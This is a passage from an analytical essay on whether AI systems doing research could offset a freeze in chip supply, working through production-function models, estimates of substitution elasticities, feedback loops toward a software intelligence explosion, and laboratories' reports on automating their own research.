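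The assumption of steady past growth may also be wrong. Ho and Whitfill note that reasoning models might have sped up software progress. If progress was still speeding up when the freeze began, it would not have settled at its long-run rate, so the estimate of 1.3 to 1.7 years of progress would no longer follow. The solution for constant E would still apply, but with a higher starting rate g.

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation to study whole economies, where research inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill warn against applying it to research inputs that grow by orders of magnitude in a few years, partly because it has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. This objection is weaker for the simplest freeze calculation, which holds inputs flat, than for forecasts with a huge increase in labour.

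A crisis that stopped chip production might also reduce investment and staff. METR's model and the AI Futures Model do not include effects through the wider economy. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, lets investment respond to AI progress and includes the cost of adjusting the stocks of capital and compute. If a laboratory lost half its researchers at the start of a freeze and never replaced them, the Cobb–Douglas version with β = 1 and α = 0.33 would give a 3.7-fold gain over three years instead of 4.3-fold. The formula treats all researchers as equally productive, so progress could slow more if the people who left were the ones who knew which experiments to run.

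## Could AI researchers make up for the missing chips?

A laboratory could not make up for a long chip freeze by hiring, because its staff cannot grow a hundredfold in a few years. But AI systems can already do part of the staff's work, and a laboratory can run more copies of them whenever it has free chips.

### Researchers that run on the same chips

AI systems write code, run experiments and look for more efficient methods. A developer can use those methods to train a more capable model on the same chips or run more copies of its existing one. Either way, the developer gains research labour and can find the next improvements sooner. If this loop kept speeding up without new hardware, forecasters would call it a software intelligence explosion.

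In a freeze, AI researchers would compete with their own experiments for chips. Human researchers use hardly any compute to design an experiment, but AI researchers run on chips that could be running experiments. Suppose a laboratory moves half of its experiment compute to AI researchers. In the production function with equal weights for labour and compute, if the elasticity of substitution is 1, the laboratory's labour must double to keep research at the same pace. If the elasticity is 0.83, labour must increase to 2.2 times its original level, and if it is 0.5, no amount of labour is enough.

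Better software eases this competition for chips. If the compute needed for a given answer falls by two-thirds each year, as the prices of open models suggest, the same AI researchers need a third as many chips a year later. The laboratory can return the freed chips to experiments or run three times as many AI researchers.

### How fast could unlimited researchers go?

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a laboratory with unlimited AI labour and fixed compute. He uses the earlier production function, writing ρ for (σ−1)/σ and α for the weight of compute:

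Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is labour. When the elasticity σ is below 1, ρ is negative.

Let K and L both start at 1, so the present pace is also 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace approaches α^(1/ρ). Davidson sets α at 0.5. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the present pace.

The table adds two other values of ρ, and two columns for finite increases in labour:

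| ρ | Elasticity σ | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× |

The value of ρ greatly changes the limit but barely changes the effect of a tenfold increase in labour. Laboratories could therefore get a good deal of help from AI without learning how high the limit is.

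Epoch AI argued for a low limit, using a ρ of −0.4 from a study of US manufacturing. Davidson says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a limit between about 2 and 100. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI laboratories don't narrow this range, since one implies no limit and the other implies that extra labour adds almost nothing.

The limit depends heavily on α, although Davidson treats α as less important. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the limit at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. The limit is also proportional to experiment compute, so using half of the experiment chips to run AI researchers would halve it.

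### Why the limit might be higher

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and he finds a limit below 10 implausible. With abundant labour, a laboratory could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of its software faster. In a washing-machine factory, people have far fewer ways to reduce the need for machinery by thinking harder. This argument relies on judgement about what AI research allows, informed by conversations with researchers. A sceptic can accept that the limit is low, which Davidson calls a viable reply. The five laboratory researchers interviewed in 2024 also disagreed widely about how much time smaller experiments would save.

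Laboratories could also improve AI in several ways, such as extrapolating from small tests, improving training data, or building better tools around existing models. Progress could continue even if just one of these needed little compute. The production function leaves out this possibility because it treats compute as essential to everything. But some methods would yield much smaller gains than others. A method that saves a few percent on every chip needs little experimentation, but it cannot replace years of growth in training compute.

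The economic estimates also have weaknesses. They often come from industries in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while AI labour could grow by several orders of magnitude. They also count extra workers without accounting for whether those workers are smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median answer was sixfold, already slightly more than the limit at ρ = −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, −0.4 is too pessimistic.

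Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero when they cover longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies need time to reorganise production around a new mix of inputs. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic for any change that can only be tested by training a model, because fast thinking does not shorten a training run.

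The strongest disagreement is over whether more efficient software can make up for missing chips by allowing more experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Sceptics answer that this does not let them run more experiments near the frontier. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments fell worldwide over the past decade without slowing progress. However, the leading laboratories avoided much of that fall by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

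Davidson puts the overall chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. AI labour could offset a freeze with much slower growth than that. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12× a year before the freeze, and at that pace a 100,000-fold increase takes over four years.

### If methods need larger training runs

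By September 2026, Davidson took one compute bottleneck more seriously. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he considers whether software progress would be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, because many advances depend on scale. He thinks this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

His reasoning uses r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does the research and r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency provides more than enough research effort for the next, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. Halving software progress for the same effort halves r. Tadepalli lists five central estimates of r, including his own, that range from 0.83 to 1.89, and halving them would put all five below 1.

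AI researchers would have trouble getting around this problem. Even an unlimited number of them, all with excellent ideas, would lack the large training runs that some of those ideas need to be useful. They could look for methods that work in smaller runs, but nobody knows how many of those are left to find.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI systems already help research enough to keep progress accelerating while staff and compute stay fixed. In their core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Their fuller model also includes economic loops, in which better AI models earn money that buys more chips and data. A freeze would break the part of those loops that adds chips, but revenue could still pay for data or for chips that other companies already own.

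Several things can weaken the core loop. AI systems may lack the judgement to choose research directions, which would leave people as the scarce input. Experiments, training runs and the AI researchers may need more chips than the laboratory has. Better models may also need data that algorithms cannot replace.

AI systems may also speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose a training method has two steps that each take half of the compute. Even if AI cuts the compute for one step to almost nothing, the whole method becomes only almost twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress is fast until the step that AI hasn't improved uses most of the remaining compute. They expect AI to help most where a program can quickly check the result, such as making code run faster.

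To test the core loop as a whole, they multiply three quantities:

- The return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about 3× a year.
- The gain in capability from better algorithms, which is about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).
- The proportional increase in research effort from one more point of capability.

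Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each point has to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point.

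A loop below the threshold can still offset part of a freeze's effect. At 9% a point, the product is about 0.6, which has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.4 in the idea-production equation. Over three years of flat compute, software that had been improving 3× a year would become about 8 times as efficient, compared with 4.3 times without the loop and 27 times if the old trend had continued. Cunningham and colleagues don't make this calculation.

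The 9% figure could be too high or too low. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and part of it probably came from running far more AI systems, which would be harder to repeat during a freeze. In an extreme case, the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference rose a hundredfold, which cannot happen again if that share is now above 1%. But 9% could also be too low for recent progress, because it is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

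Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR that the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They don't think the evidence for any one bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### More abilities and cheaper researchers

In Tadepalli's model, AI has to both take on new research tasks and do known ones with less compute. At his baseline elasticity of 0.61, if AI can do only half of the tasks and people have to do the rest, even unlimited AI labour cannot make research more than about 6 times as fast. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times, but reaching it takes an enormous amount of AI labour. If models learn new tasks without needing less compute to run, the laboratory has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more work.

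Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. His baseline is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. In simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion.

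In this model, compute means only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The model assumes that experiments and training runs use no chips, so they don't take any away from the AI researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes experiment compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

The omission also affects his estimate from past data. The efficiency return of 1.07 compares growth in efficiency with growth in research staff alone, but experiment compute was also growing quickly. With Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of staff and compute, which grew about 3.2× a year, the return falls to about 0.8. At 0.8, efficiency would improve too slowly for progress to accelerate on a fixed number of chips, though the uncertainty range includes values above 1.

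### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on current practice comes from companies describing their own work. Anthropic's index of research automation covers 378 categories of model research and development, weighted by staff time. In September 2026, the company reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It has not published the individual tasks or their ratings, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders cannot check the total.

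Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes a test in which Claude has to make the training code for a small model run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. But a 52-fold speedup is possible only if the starting code is very inefficient. On the code from the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already spent two years improving, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%.

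In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, using about $18,000 of compute, while two people closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Failures like this are why laboratories use compute on larger tests.

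OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) notes that this claim relies on the company's own metrics. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. An AI workday measures running time and may produce much less than a person's workday. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

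OpenAI's researchers were also running a record number of experiments each, but the company's compute had grown considerably since 2025. Its figures don't show how much of the increase came from AI labour and how much from more chips. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

Evidence from outside the laboratories suggests smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4× to 2×, also by their own estimate. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, but it tested systems from early 2025. In Prime Intellect's tests on the speedrun, AI models improved on existing methods but made no progress when every idea had to be new.

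People are still a bottleneck in some of this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. While such bottlenecks last, extra AI researchers add less than you would expect from their number. Removing the bottlenecks would make research faster, but it would also make the chip shortage matter more.

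### What AI labour would have to achieve

The idea-production equation gives a rough idea of how much research effort would be enough. The table assumes that software was improving 3× a year when the freeze began and that λ is 1. It shows how much larger research effort would have to be after three years:

| Goal | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep software improving 3× a year | 5.2× | 27× |
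| Also replace 4×-a-year growth in training compute | 94× | 3,900× |

With Davidson's equal weights, ρ at −0.2 and experiment compute held constant, labour would have to grow about 62-fold to meet the first goal if β is 0.5, and about 20-million-fold if β is 1. The increase is so large when β is 1 because the required effort of 27× is close to the limit of 32×. Both figures in the second row are above that limit.

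So AI labour could plausibly preserve much of the old pace of software progress if improvements get harder to find only slowly. It could offset the whole freeze only if research needed much less compute than it seems to today, or if AI found large gains that don't depend on scale. The existing chips would also have to run enough capable AI researchers while leaving enough compute for experiments. No laboratory has published the figures needed to judge this.

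The outcome depends heavily on how capable AI systems are when the freeze begins. Davidson uses the term "AI–human parity" for the point at which a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. He expects the two together to make much more progress than either alone, perhaps 10 times as much, because they have different strengths. A tenfold increase would exceed the 5.2× target in the table but fall short of the 27× one.

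Progress past that point would require new kinds of training data. AI systems learned today's research methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and no such material would exist for methods that AI invents. A laboratory would have to use scarce chips to generate examples, or find ways for models to learn from fewer examples. Forethought expects such data problems to slow a software intelligence explosion by less than a factor of two, but that estimate is not specific to a freeze in chip supply.

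A laboratory that was well short of parity when the freeze began would have to reach it through better software and any gains from moving chips into larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon to software, and most of the rest to growing compute. On that estimate, AI systems would gain research ability at less than half the usual rate even if software progress did not slow. Timing also matters in the AI Futures Project's runs, where the delay is much longer if compute stops growing in 2027 than if it stops in 2029.
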